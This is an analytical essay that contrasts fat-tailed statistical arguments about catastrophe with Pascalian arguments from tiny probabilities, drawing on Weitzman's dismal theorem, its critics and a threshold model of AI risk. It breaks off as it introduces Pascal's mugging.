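# Fat-tailed harm and tiny probabilities of enormous harm: two arguments about catastrophe, and which one the case for AI risk uses

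## The two arguments, and how to tell them apart

Large catastrophes are rare, so deciding how much to spend on preventing them means weighing a small chance against a very large loss. There are two arguments that people give such events too little weight. The statistical argument is that for some kinds of harm, such as hurricane damage and pandemics, very large events are likelier than ordinary experience suggests and account for much of the average harm. The other argument comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. If the value of an action is the size of what it might achieve multiplied by the chance of achieving it, a large enough stake can make up for any improbability. One chance in a billion billion of averting an astronomical disaster may outrank everything else a person could do.

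Both arguments appear in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill most people or take control of the world from them. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, put "runaway rogue computers" on a short list of possible fat-tailed disasters, alongside pandemics and asteroids. Sceptics tend to call worry about AI a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something so vast that its tiny probability seems not to matter. A common reply, according to an April 2026 forum post called *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is high. That reply is a third argument, which involves neither fat tails nor astronomical stakes and can be right or wrong independently of the other two.

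### Expected loss and the shape of a tail

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 and a separate 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $100 plus $500, or $600. Most of that comes from the rarer loss. The $600 is the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble. An average can be far from the usual outcome, which in this case is losing nothing.

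A severity distribution gives the probability of each size of loss when a harmful event occurs, but not how often such events occur. Its tail covers the largest losses. In a thin tail, the probability of larger losses falls exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly fits human height. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly, typically as a power of the size of the loss. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) compares height with wealth, a standard example of a fat-tailed quantity. Two strangers with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely 2.05 metres tall each, while two strangers with a combined wealth of $36 million most likely have about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

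The same events can have a thin tail by one measure and a fat tail by another. Conte and Kelly (2021) point out in *Understanding the Improbable* that Patricia, the most intense hurricane on record, had a central pressure only 1.1% below the previous record. By contrast, the second most damaging hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third.

The best-known fat-tailed distribution is the power law, also called the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *m*/*x* raised to a fixed power, called the tail exponent. When *x* is ten times as large, that chance is a tenth as large if the exponent is 1 and a hundredth as large if it is 2. A lower exponent therefore means a fatter tail. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes that if losses have no cap, their average is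 infinite when the exponent is 1 or below.

A thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution can give similar probabilities for moderate outcomes but very different probabilities for extreme ones. Weitzman's example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a normal distribution and a power law so that both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the power law gave a 1.4% chance, 20,000 times the normal distribution's 7 in 10 million.

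Fat tails make moderate surprises rarer and huge ones more common, so, as Taleb warns, they do not mean more frequent trouble. In a normal distribution, 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the average. Fattening the tails, in the way financial markets do, raises that share to between 75% and 95%. Conte and Kelly put the probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average at 0.13% under a normal distribution and 1.5% under a power law with exponent 3. A fat-tailed danger can therefore look calmer than a thin-tailed one for long periods.

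Sources use the term "fat tails" differently, and Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, remarks that it has no generally accepted definition. Conte and Kelly reserve it for tails that behave like a power law and use "heavy" for those that fall off somewhat faster. Taleb uses it a little more widely, for extremely thick tails in general. Weitzman uses the usual boundary between thin and fat tails but applies it to the logarithm of the loss in welfare. This is a much stronger condition, because a loss whose logarithm follows a power law always has an infinite average.

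### The premises

The fat-tail argument runs as follows.

1. For some harmful process, the severity distribution has a fat tail.
2. The tail is fat enough that rare, extreme events make up a large share of the expected loss.
3. Ordinary experience contains few or no such events, so people who judge from it underestimate the expected loss.
4. People ought to decide how much prevention is worth by looking at the expected loss.
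5. Therefore people who judge from ordinary experience put too little into preventing the extreme events.

The first two premises are claims about the world, and evidence can count against them. The second premise does not follow from the first. For example, a power law that starts at 1,000 deaths and has an exponent of 2 has a fat tail, yet its average is 2,000 deaths, and events with more than a million deaths account for only 2 of those 2,000. The conclusion also assumes that someone can prevent or limit the extreme events. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids. If no policy can stop the worst impacts, they have no bearing on which policy to choose, however much they add to the expected loss.

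The Pascalian argument has a different structure.

1. Some action has a probability, perhaps a minute one, of preventing a loss of astronomical size.
2. The worth of an action is its expected value, however small the probabilities and however large the stakes.
3. The stake is so large that, even after multiplication by the minute probability, it exceeds the expected value of any alternative.
4. Therefore the action takes priority over every alternative, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

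*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blog post, gives an example of the argument from tiny probabilities and presents it as silly: the long-term future involves septillions of sentient beings, so even a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving it is the most important thing anyone could be doing. (With one septillion beings, the product is 1,000 beings.) The post objects that people can reason tolerably about chances of 1 in 100, and with practice 1 in 10,000, but nobody can estimate a chance like one in a sextillion. A different objection accepts the number but denies that a rational person must act on it, and no record of past disasters would settle that dispute.

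The third argument, from a sizeable probability, is the plainest.

1. If nobody does anything more, the catastrophe has an ordinary probability, such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.
2. The loss would be very large by everyday standards, for example the deaths of most people now alive.
3. Some available action would lower the probability by enough to justify its cost.
4. Therefore the action is worth taking.

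This argument needs a defensible probability in the first premise and a real effect in the third. It does not depend on the shape of a tail, since it can concern a single outcome with a single probability, and it does not require any stake beyond the people now living. The first premise is about baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if nothing more is done. The third is about the probability of making a difference, which is the probability that a given person, budget or policy prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The baseline risk can be high while the probability of making a difference is tiny. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* makes the fair point that a high baseline risk does not by itself show that an action is not Pascalian.

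### Three cases

Case A is a hypothetical fat-tailed danger, a type of disaster that kills at least 1,000 people whenever it occurs. Its death toll follows a power law with exponent 1, so the chance of more than *x* deaths is 1,000/*x*. Half of these disasters kill fewer than 2,000 people, but one in a thousand kills more than a million.

We can find the expected loss by dividing the range of death tolls into tenfold bands. The band from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths holds 90% of the disasters and contributes about 2,300 deaths to the expected loss (1,000 times the natural logarithm of 10). The band from 10,000 to 100,000 holds 9% and also contributes about 2,300, because disasters there are ten times as large and a tenth as likely. Every later band contributes the same amount, so with no upper limit on deaths, the expected loss is infinite.

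Deaths among people now alive cannot exceed about 8 billion. The bands up to that limit contribute some 15,900 deaths to the expected loss, and the 1 in 8 million chance of reaching it contributes another 1,000. The total is about 16,900, eight times the median. Disasters with more than a million deaths make up 59% of the expected loss, but someone who had lived through a hundred disasters of this type would have a 90% chance of never having seen one that large. If a thin-tailed danger has the same minimum and median, and the probability halves with every additional 1,000 deaths, the expected loss is about 2,400 and the chance of more than a million deaths is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

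Case B is the Pascalian case, a 10⁻²⁰ probability of losing 10⁴⁰ lives. The number of lives makes sense only if it includes people who might live in the far future. The expected loss is 10²⁰ lives. Case C is a 5% chance that everyone now alive dies, which comes to 400 million expected deaths.

Two tests can tell the arguments apart. The first is to cap the loss, here at 8 billion deaths. The second is to ignore tiny probabilities. Here that means treating as impossible any single event with a probability under one in a million, and any loss with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded.

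| | Expected loss, no limit | Loss capped at 8 billion deaths | Tiny probabilities dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: power law, exponent 1 | infinite | about 16,900 | about 13,800 |
| Case B: 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 |
| Case C: 5% chance of 8 billion deaths | 400 million | 400 million | 400 million |

In Case A, dropping tiny probabilities removes every disaster above a billion deaths but leaves 82% of the capped figure. In Case B, the cap reduces the figure to less than a billionth of one death, and dropping tiny probabilities reduces it to zero. Neither test changes the figure in Case C.

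### What the tests show

Both tests go back to an eighteenth-century puzzle about gambling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* covers its history. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible prize adds exactly $1 to the expected winnings, because each is twice as large as the one before and half as likely. There is no limit to the number of possible prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite. A player who goes by expected value should therefore pay any price for the game, even though it returns $4 or less three times in four. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér proposed a cap on the usefulness of money, arguing that a sensible person gets no more use from larger sums than from 10 or 20 million coins. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance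 of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which is about that small.

Capping the stake shows whether a conclusion depends on its size. The cap is only a test, and a person who thinks that future generations count as much as the present one has good reason to reject a cap of 8 billion as an ethical rule. But if the conclusion no longer follows under the cap, the argument for it depends on that ethical view, and a critic can fairly ask for a defence of the view.

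Dropping tiny probabilities shows whether a conclusion depends on chances too small for anyone to check, but the result also depends on the threshold. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, Case A keeps about 9,200 deaths, or 55% of its capped value, so it weakens gradually as the threshold rises. Nordhaus avoids picking a single threshold by repeating the calculation with several. For example, a building code might consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and so forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. If the safe distance slowly settles as the cut-off is lowered to 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, rare earthquakes matter to a limited degree, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance. Case A shows weak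 tail dominance with the cap and strong tail dominance without it.

Whether a chance is negligible also depends on how outcomes are grouped. Every possible order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a rule that discarded each improbable outcome separately would discard all of them, even though one must occur. The test in Case A therefore applies to the chance of exceeding a given size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that it makes little sense to ignore half a million one-in-a-million events. If disasters of the Case A type happened 1,000 times in a century, the chance that at least one killed more than a billion people would be about 1 in 1,000, which few people would call negligible. A thousand repetitions of Case B would raise its probability only to 10⁻¹⁷.

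### Why the arguments look alike

All three cases sound nearly the same when described in words. The abstract of *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes the subject as "low-probability, high-impact catastrophes", a phrase that would fit a stranger's threat to torture trillions equally well. "Low probability" is too broad to be useful. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "extremely unlikely" for anything between 0 and 5%. That range includes most of the risks that people insure against, such as car crashes. It also includes the one-in-a-thousand disasters that dominate Case A, the 10⁻²⁰ of Case B and, just barely, the 5% chance of human extinction in Case C. The probabilities in Cases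 A and B differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

The arithmetic looks similar too. Each argument multiplies a probability by a loss, and in Cases A and B the product comes largely from events that nobody has witnessed. Even a sceptic who distrusts that kind of multiplication has reason to ask which argument is being made, because the objections differ. The objection that 10⁻²⁰ is an invented number doesn't apply to a severity distribution fitted to data, and a 5% estimate that never relied on a fat tail is unaffected by evidence that the tail is thin.

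### Where the fat-tail argument becomes Pascalian

The two arguments do overlap, though, and Case A is at the edge of that overlap. Prizes in the St. Petersburg game follow a power law with exponent 1, so the chance of winning at least *x* dollars is 2/*x* for every possible prize *x*. Case A is close to the same game, with deaths in place of dollars.

The deciding factor is how much each further tenfold band of harm adds to the average. Weitzman describes a race in the tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise. With an exponent above 1, probabilities fall faster than damages rise. At an exponent of 2, for example, each band adds a tenth of what the previous one did, and the average is finite with or without a cap. At exactly 1, the bands contribute equally. Below 1, damages rise faster than probabilities fall, and at an exponent of 0.5 each band adds about three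 times as much as the one before.

With an exponent of 1 or below and no cap, the average loss is infinite because of ever rarer and larger events. Whatever threshold one picks, losses above it contribute an infinite amount to the expected loss, while losses below it contribute a finite amount. Someone who infers from the infinite average that any amount of spending on prevention is justified is therefore relying on losses of unlimited size and vanishing probability, which is the Pascalian argument. Pascalian arguments are so hard to answer because they still hold when the probability is made smaller, and the same is true here. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, call the St. Petersburg game contagious because any probability above zero of getting to play it has infinite expected value. Likewise, if the severity distribution has an infinite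 average, the expected loss is infinite whether the harmful process has a 50% chance of starting or one in a trillion.

The change is gradual in practice. At an exponent of 1.01, the uncapped average is finite, about 101,000 deaths, but 87% of it comes from disasters rarer than one in a million. At 1.1, such disasters account for 28% of the average.

A cap prevents all this, and Conte and Kelly argue that in a finite world some cap must exist. Strictly speaking, a capped distribution no longer has a fat tail, but it can come arbitrarily close if the cap is high enough. Weitzman accepts that a cap removes the infinity in his "dismal theorem", a result about how ignorance of the extremes affects expected loss. But he holds that the problem returns, because the answer then depends on the cap and nobody knows where to put it. How serious this is depends on the exponent. In Case A, raising the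 cap from 8 billion to 10⁴⁰, a factor of about 10³⁰, raises the expected loss only about fivefold, from 16,900 to about 86,000. With an exponent of 0.5, the same change raises it from 5.7 million to 6 × 10²¹, which is Case B again, and only about a billion of that remains once tiny probabilities are dropped. With the cap left at 8 billion, however, the distribution with exponent 0.5 is not Pascalian, because its chance of reaching the cap is about 1 in 2,800.

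Counting deaths naturally limits how large the harm can be, but only if the worst outcome also has a finite value. Economists often use a formula for welfare in which the loss becomes infinite as consumption, the goods and services people have to live on, falls to zero. Nordhaus applies this formula to an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Society should pay whether the probability of impact is 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

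## Theorems about fat tails: how ignorance of the extremes raises expected loss

The dismal theorem, which Weitzman published in 2009, combines the welfare formula from the asteroid example, in which zero consumption is infinitely bad, with ignorance of how widely outcomes can vary. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from extreme outcomes is infinite however much evidence we have about ordinary ones, unless something else limits how bad the extremes can be. Weitzman wrote about climate change, which he found more worrying than asteroids or genetic engineering, but he thought the theorem might also apply to other dangers.

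### From a bell curve to a power law

The model sets consumption today at 1 and compares it with consumption roughly two centuries from now. *Y* is the natural logarithm of that future consumption, so a *Y* of 0 means no change, and each unit below 0 divides consumption by about 2.7. In the simplest version, *Y* follows a normal distribution, and the analyst knows its average but has to estimate its spread, *s*.

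The analyst has *n* observations, which Weitzman loosely equates with the findings of *n* studies. The analyst also needs a prior, which describes how probable each value of *s* seemed before the observations. Weitzman's prior is proportional to *s* to the power −*k*, so a higher *k* means more initial confidence that the spread is not large. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, combines the prior with the observations.

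A finite sample can't completely rule out a spread much larger than the one it shows. The analyst therefore has to average over normal curves of every width, weighting each by its probability. The widest curves get very little weight, but they account for nearly all the extreme outcomes. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. With ten observations and a *k* of 1, the chance that *Y* falls more than five estimated standard deviations below its average is about 1 in 3,700. If the analyst knew that the estimated spread was exactly right, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. For ten standard deviations, the two figures are 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 10²³.

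The height of the curve falls as a power law with exponent *n* + *k*, where *n* is the amount of data and *k* is the strength of prior knowledge. The tail exponent, which describes the chance of exceeding a given level, is *n* + *k* − 1. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount restores the normal curve. The result does not depend on starting with a normal curve, because an unknown scale fattens the tail of almost any distribution, even one with hard limits, as long as the analyst does not know where the limits are.

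Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, depends on risk aversion, a number that economists often set at about 2. At that value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. Marginal utility therefore grows exponentially as *Y* falls, while the probability shrinks only as a power. Suppose *n* + *k* is 11. Between a *Y* of −10 and a *Y* of −20, far out in the tail, the height of the curve falls by a factor of about 2,000, while marginal utility rises by a factor of 485 million. Average marginal utility is infinite. In Weitzman's model, that average sets how much people today should give up to provide one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, so that amount is infinite too.

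The more evidence there is, the more the infinity depends on levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. With risk aversion of 2, once *Y* falls below roughly −(*n* + *k*)/2, marginal utility rises proportionally faster than probability falls. If *n* + *k* is 11, consumption at that point is 0.4% of today's. If *n* + *k* is 101, it is about 10⁻²² of today's, which is less than one grain of rice for the whole world.

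### Two curves that fit the same evidence

The two climate sensitivity curves that Weitzman published in 2011, described earlier, are a simple practical example of the statistical half of the theorem. They agree at 3°C and 4.5°C but differ above that.

| Chance of warming of at least | 3°C | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 50% | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Normal distribution | 50% | 15% | 2% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

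The power law in the table has a tail exponent of about 3, so average warming is finite. Its tail is much thinner than the one in Case A but still makes a large difference to policy. If greenhouse gases level off at the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the power law and the normal distribution give similar chances of at least 5°C of warming (38% and 42%). For at least 10°C, the power law gives 4.8% and the normal distribution 0.64%. At 500 parts per million, the power law gives a 0.83% chance of at least 10°C, and the normal distribution gives about one in 10 billion.

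Weitzman's estimates of the tail were higher, and Nordhaus disputed them. In 2009 Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 published studies and got about 7°C. After a rough allowance for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing soils and the seabed, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that combining independent studies narrows the uncertainty, and that averaging their percentiles ignores this. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the 22 studies are mostly rival models, not repeated samples from one correct model. He added that he would still be concerned if the chance of more than 10°C were only 2%. Nordhaus has the stronger statistical argument if the studies are at least partly independent. But both were arguing about probabilities of a few per cent, which are far larger than the 10⁻²⁰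 of a Pascalian argument.

### What removing a risk of ruin is worth

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption at a level *D*, for "death", below which utility is zero. He linked the floor to a parameter, λ, that measures how much a society would pay to avoid a small risk of destruction. With a λ of 1,000, it would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of dying suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought that λ should be much higher for civilisation, or for life on Earth.

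With risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and the utility of consuming *C* is 1 + λ − 1/*C*. Today's consumption of 1 therefore has a utility of λ. If the probability of ruin is *p*, expected utility is (1 − *p*)λ. Now suppose society can remove the risk by paying a share *w* of its consumption. It keeps 1 − *w*, which has a utility of 1 + λ − 1/(1 − *w*). The most it should pay is the share that makes the two utilities equal:

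*w* = λ*p*/(1 + λ*p*)

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and the probability *p* is 0.005. Then λ*p* is 5, and society should pay up to five-sixths of its consumption.

| Probability of ruin | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million | λ = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

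The argument is not Pascalian as long as λ stays fixed. With a λ of 1,000, removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth only a millionth of consumption. The 83% figure still holds if we drop all probabilities below one in a million. It falls to 33%, still an enormous sum, if we limit the stake to what people would pay to protect their own lives, a λ of about 100. But as λ goes to infinity, every probability above zero comes to justify spending nearly everything, which is both the Pascalian argument and the limit that the dismal theorem describes.

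The 83% example is an argument from a sizeable probability and a high value placed on civilisation. It has one outcome with one probability, so it doesn't involve a fat tail. A fat tail matters here only as a reason to believe that the probability is 1 in 200 rather than one in a billion.

The formula also assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. If the payment only halved a 1 in 200 risk, society should still pay up to 71% of its consumption. If it lowered the probability by one in a million, society should pay up to 0.1%. The formula ignores delay as well, though Weitzman was writing about a catastrophe that might take centuries to arrive.

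In 2011 Weitzman tried a cruder calculation. Americans valued a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. For the sake of argument, he treated warming of at least 10°C as the death of humanity. If the chance of that was 1 in 20, each person should pay a twentieth of 200 years' income, or ten years' income, to avoid it. He admitted that the example was easy to criticise. With a λ of 200 and the same probability, the formula gives 91% of consumption.

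### Where the fat tail comes from

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, traces the fat tail to Weitzman's choice of prior. A prior proportional to a power of *s* already has a fat tail, and even a thousand observations do not remove it. Some statisticians prefer to choose a prior by the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond a few stated facts. Here that gives an exponential prior, and Millner points out that the power law then disappears.

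Average marginal utility is still infinite under an exponential prior on the spread *s*, even though Millner's definition, which reserves "fat" for power-law tails, would count that prior as a cure. For a given *s*, with a normal distribution and risk aversion of 2, average marginal utility grows in proportion to *e* to the power 2*s*², which is faster than an exponential prior shrinks. A finite average requires a prior that falls about as fast as a narrow normal curve, or a hard limit on *s*. The choice of prior therefore matters even more than Millner's example suggests, because a fairly mild-looking assumption about spreads that nobody has observed can determine whether the average is finite.

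Nordhaus would cap the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 12°C. He takes this figure from ice cores covering 400,000 years, which show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the raw relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes, so he treats it as an upper bound. With that limit and a damage formula that never reduces consumption to zero, expected loss is finite.

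Millner answers that damage can be unlimited even if warming is limited. The usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption instead reaches zero at some attainable temperature, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite. The expected loss is then still infinite, but the argument no longer depends on a fat tail, or on a tail of any kind. A single outcome in which consumption reaches zero would be enough, even with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

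Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail in consumption itself may not make average marginal utility infinite. The theorem applies when the *logarithm* of consumption has a power-law tail. If consumption itself approaches zero along a power law, average marginal utility is infinite only when risk aversion is high relative to the tail exponent. Nordhaus fitted power laws to ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With risk aversion of 2, average marginal utility is finite for both exponents. The falls came mostly from wars and commodity-price shocks in single countries, so they are weak evidence about an unprecedented global catastrophe.

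### A price is not a policy

Another objection is that the theorem gives the price of one guaranteed unit of future consumption but doesn't evaluate any actual policy. Millner attributes this point to several economists and develops it. An infinite price for the first unit means only that society should set *something* aside. Once people in the future are certain to have a store of goods, their consumption can't fall to zero, so the price of another unit becomes finite and the best amount to set aside is less than everything.

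Millner doubts that anyone can guarantee such a store against climate change, and offers a version of the theorem that includes policy. It assumes that at very high temperatures consumption falls in proportion to 1/*T*², where *T* is the warming, as in Nordhaus's climate model. It also assumes that the height of the probability curve falls in proportion to 1/*T*², as one simple model of climate feedbacks implies. With risk aversion of 2, the loss of utility grows as *T*², which cancels the falling probability. Each further degree then adds as much to the expected loss as the last, so the expected loss is infinite under any policy that leaves the tail as fat as before. Risk aversion would have to be below 1.5 for the expected loss to be finite.

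So the theorem can be extended to policy under assumptions that climate economists already use, which answers the complaint about policy. The complaint about infinite stakes remains, because Millner's version still needs warming with no upper limit and consumption with no floor.

### Limits on how bad ruin can be

Nordhaus mainly objects to the welfare formula, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same formula in his own models. If the formula breaks down at the extremes, results from those models also depend on an unsettled assumption about extremes. That is a good reply to Nordhaus, but it does not show that ruin is infinitely bad.

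*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) examines what happens when marginal utility has a maximum. In its model, *T* degrees of warming divides consumption by 1 + *T*, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed power law with an exponent of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. If marginal utility has no maximum and is set at 1 today, its expected value is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one.

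If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, Pindyck's formulas give about 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one, so the thin tail justifies more spending. If it stops at 10°C, the two are nearly equal, at 12.6 and 12.8. If it stops at 15°C, they are 13.0 and 17.0, and the fat tail justifies more. The thin tail can justify more spending because its distribution gives a higher probability of moderate warming, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C against 23% for the fat-tailed one. Moderate warming makes up more of the total when marginal utility stops rising at a lower temperature.

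Pindyck concludes that the distinction between fat and thin tails gives little guidance by itself. He argues that the case for paying to avert a catastrophe needs a significant probability, which can be small, and a large benefit from averting it. He thus replaces the fat-tail argument with the argument from a sizeable probability. He adds that the money to avert every catastrophe comes from the same income. If each of twelve catastrophes, considered alone, justified spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%. Weitzman's formula keeps the total below 100% if it is applied to all the risks together. Under the formula, removing one 1 in 200 risk is worth 83% of consumption, and removing two is worth about 91%.

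Millner prefers a welfare formula in which risk aversion falls to zero as consumption approaches zero, instead of a sudden cut-off. The loss at zero consumption is then finite, but the result still depends on a parameter that nobody has measured. In one of Millner's examples, moving that parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further has little effect.

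Millner also cites a theorem that, when utility has a limit, changes to sufficiently improbable events cannot reverse a preference between two policies, and concludes that the dismal theorem is no guide to choosing policies. That conclusion goes too far, because how improbable the events must be depends on the size of the limit. Utility has a limit in every column of the table above, but with a λ of 1 trillion, a one-in-a-billion risk still justifies spending nearly everything.

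Society's loss can be infinite even if each person's loss is finite. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but people differ in their risk aversion, which has no upper limit. If society adds up their utilities, a very small and extremely risk-averse minority can make the total loss infinite. A more basic problem with Weitzman's model is that consumption can fall to almost nothing while the number of people stays the same. A catastrophe on that scale would kill most of them, so how bad it would be depends on how one values the existence of more or fewer people. Millner's preferred way of valuing population size gives catastrophes less weight.

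### Why a bounded loss is thin-tailed, and how much that matters

A capped distribution does not strictly have a fat tail. So if the worst possible loss from climate change, a pandemic or an AI takeover is finite, these losses are thin-tailed by definition, whatever their distribution looks like below the maximum. The dismal theorem then does not apply to them.

Weitzman accepts this and calls infinity a sideshow. His main reply to all the critics is that the answer then depends on an unknown cap. He does not think society should spend 100% of its income on climate change, or that economists should stop weighing costs and benefits. He wants economists to try many assumptions about the extremes and to admit when the answer depends on which ones they choose.

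How much the floor matters depends on how much people know. Suppose the estimated standard deviation of *Y* is 0.5, risk aversion is 2, *k* is 1 and marginal utility today is 1. With ten observations, outcomes at or below the floor add only about 0.02 to expected marginal utility if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and about 0.04 if it is 0.1%, so moving the floor makes almost no difference. It starts to matter only at absurdly low levels, such as one millionth, where those outcomes add about 45. With only three observations, they add about 14 at a floor of 1% and 410 at a floor of 0.1%. Weitzman's reply is therefore strong when evidence is scarce, as he believes it is for climate change, but even a moderate amount of evidence makes it weak.

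The willingness-to-pay formula gives a similar result. The share worth paying rises from 9% to 91% as λ*p* goes from 0.1 to 10. For a probability of 1 in 200, this corresponds to λ rising from 20 to 2,000, a range that includes both of Weitzman's illustrative values. For a probability of one in a billion, it corresponds to λ rising from 100 million to 10 billion. An unknown cap is therefore a difficulty for risks of ordinary size, but for minute risks it matters only to someone who puts an astronomical value on survival.

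Weitzman also argues that a policymaker who can't choose between a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. The arithmetic supports him, because giving equal weight to the two climate curves makes the chance of at least 10°C about 0.7%, which is half the power law's figure and 10,000 times the normal distribution's. This is ordinary averaging as long as the loss is finite. If the loss were infinite, any chance at all that the fat-tailed model is right would be enough to decide the policy, and the argument would be Pascalian again.

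### A model of abrupt changes in AI systems

The dismal theorem is hard to apply to an AI catastrophe because it requires data. Without observations, Weitzman's prior does not add up to a finite total, so it yields no probabilities. Looser evidence might count as observations, as climate studies do for Weitzman, but someone would first have to say what it measures.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a fat tail from the way harm might arise. The model uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when some condition passes a threshold. That condition, the control parameter, varies at random and might be the computing power used to train an AI system, the AI's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Perrier assumes that harm is zero below the threshold, and that above it the system jumps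 to a new state, with the harm determined by how far the new state is from the old one.

The result depends on the size of the jump. Suppose harm is largest just past the threshold and has no upper limit, for example because it is proportional to 1 divided by the distance beyond the threshold. Harm then exceeds a large value *y* only if the parameter lands within a distance proportional to 1/*y* of the threshold, and the chance of that is also proportional to 1/*y*. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, as in Case A, and it arises even if the control parameter has a thin tail. But the power law comes almost entirely from the assumption about harm near the threshold, and Perrier gives no example of an AI system in which harm grows without limit as the parameter approaches a threshold from above.

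Perrier's worked example, a standard form called a fold, behaves differently. The gap between the new state and the old one grows as the square root of the parameter's distance past the threshold. Harm starts at zero and grows slowly, so a very large harm requires the parameter to go very far past the threshold, and the tail of the harm comes from the tail of the parameter. Suppose harm is proportional to the change of state. If the parameter follows a normal distribution, harm has a thin tail. If the parameter follows a power law with an exponent of 2, harm follows one with an exponent of 4, which has a thinner tail than the parameter's.

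The theorem in Perrier's paper treats these two cases as one. It requires the distance from the threshold to shrink towards zero as harm grows, but in the fold that distance increases. The model establishes only that a threshold produces a fat tail if the jump is unbounded near the threshold, or if the control parameter already has a fat tail. Perrier has no data on which of these conditions, if either, holds in real AI systems.

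## Theorems about tiny probabilities: why enormous stakes are hard to ignore and hard to obey

The dismal theorem becomes a Pascalian argument when nothing limits the loss. Decision theorists instead start by assuming a tiny probability and an enormous stake, and work out which ways of responding to them are consistent. They find that every consistent way has a serious drawback.

### The mugger's arithmetic

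Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people using magic powers from outside our universe. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

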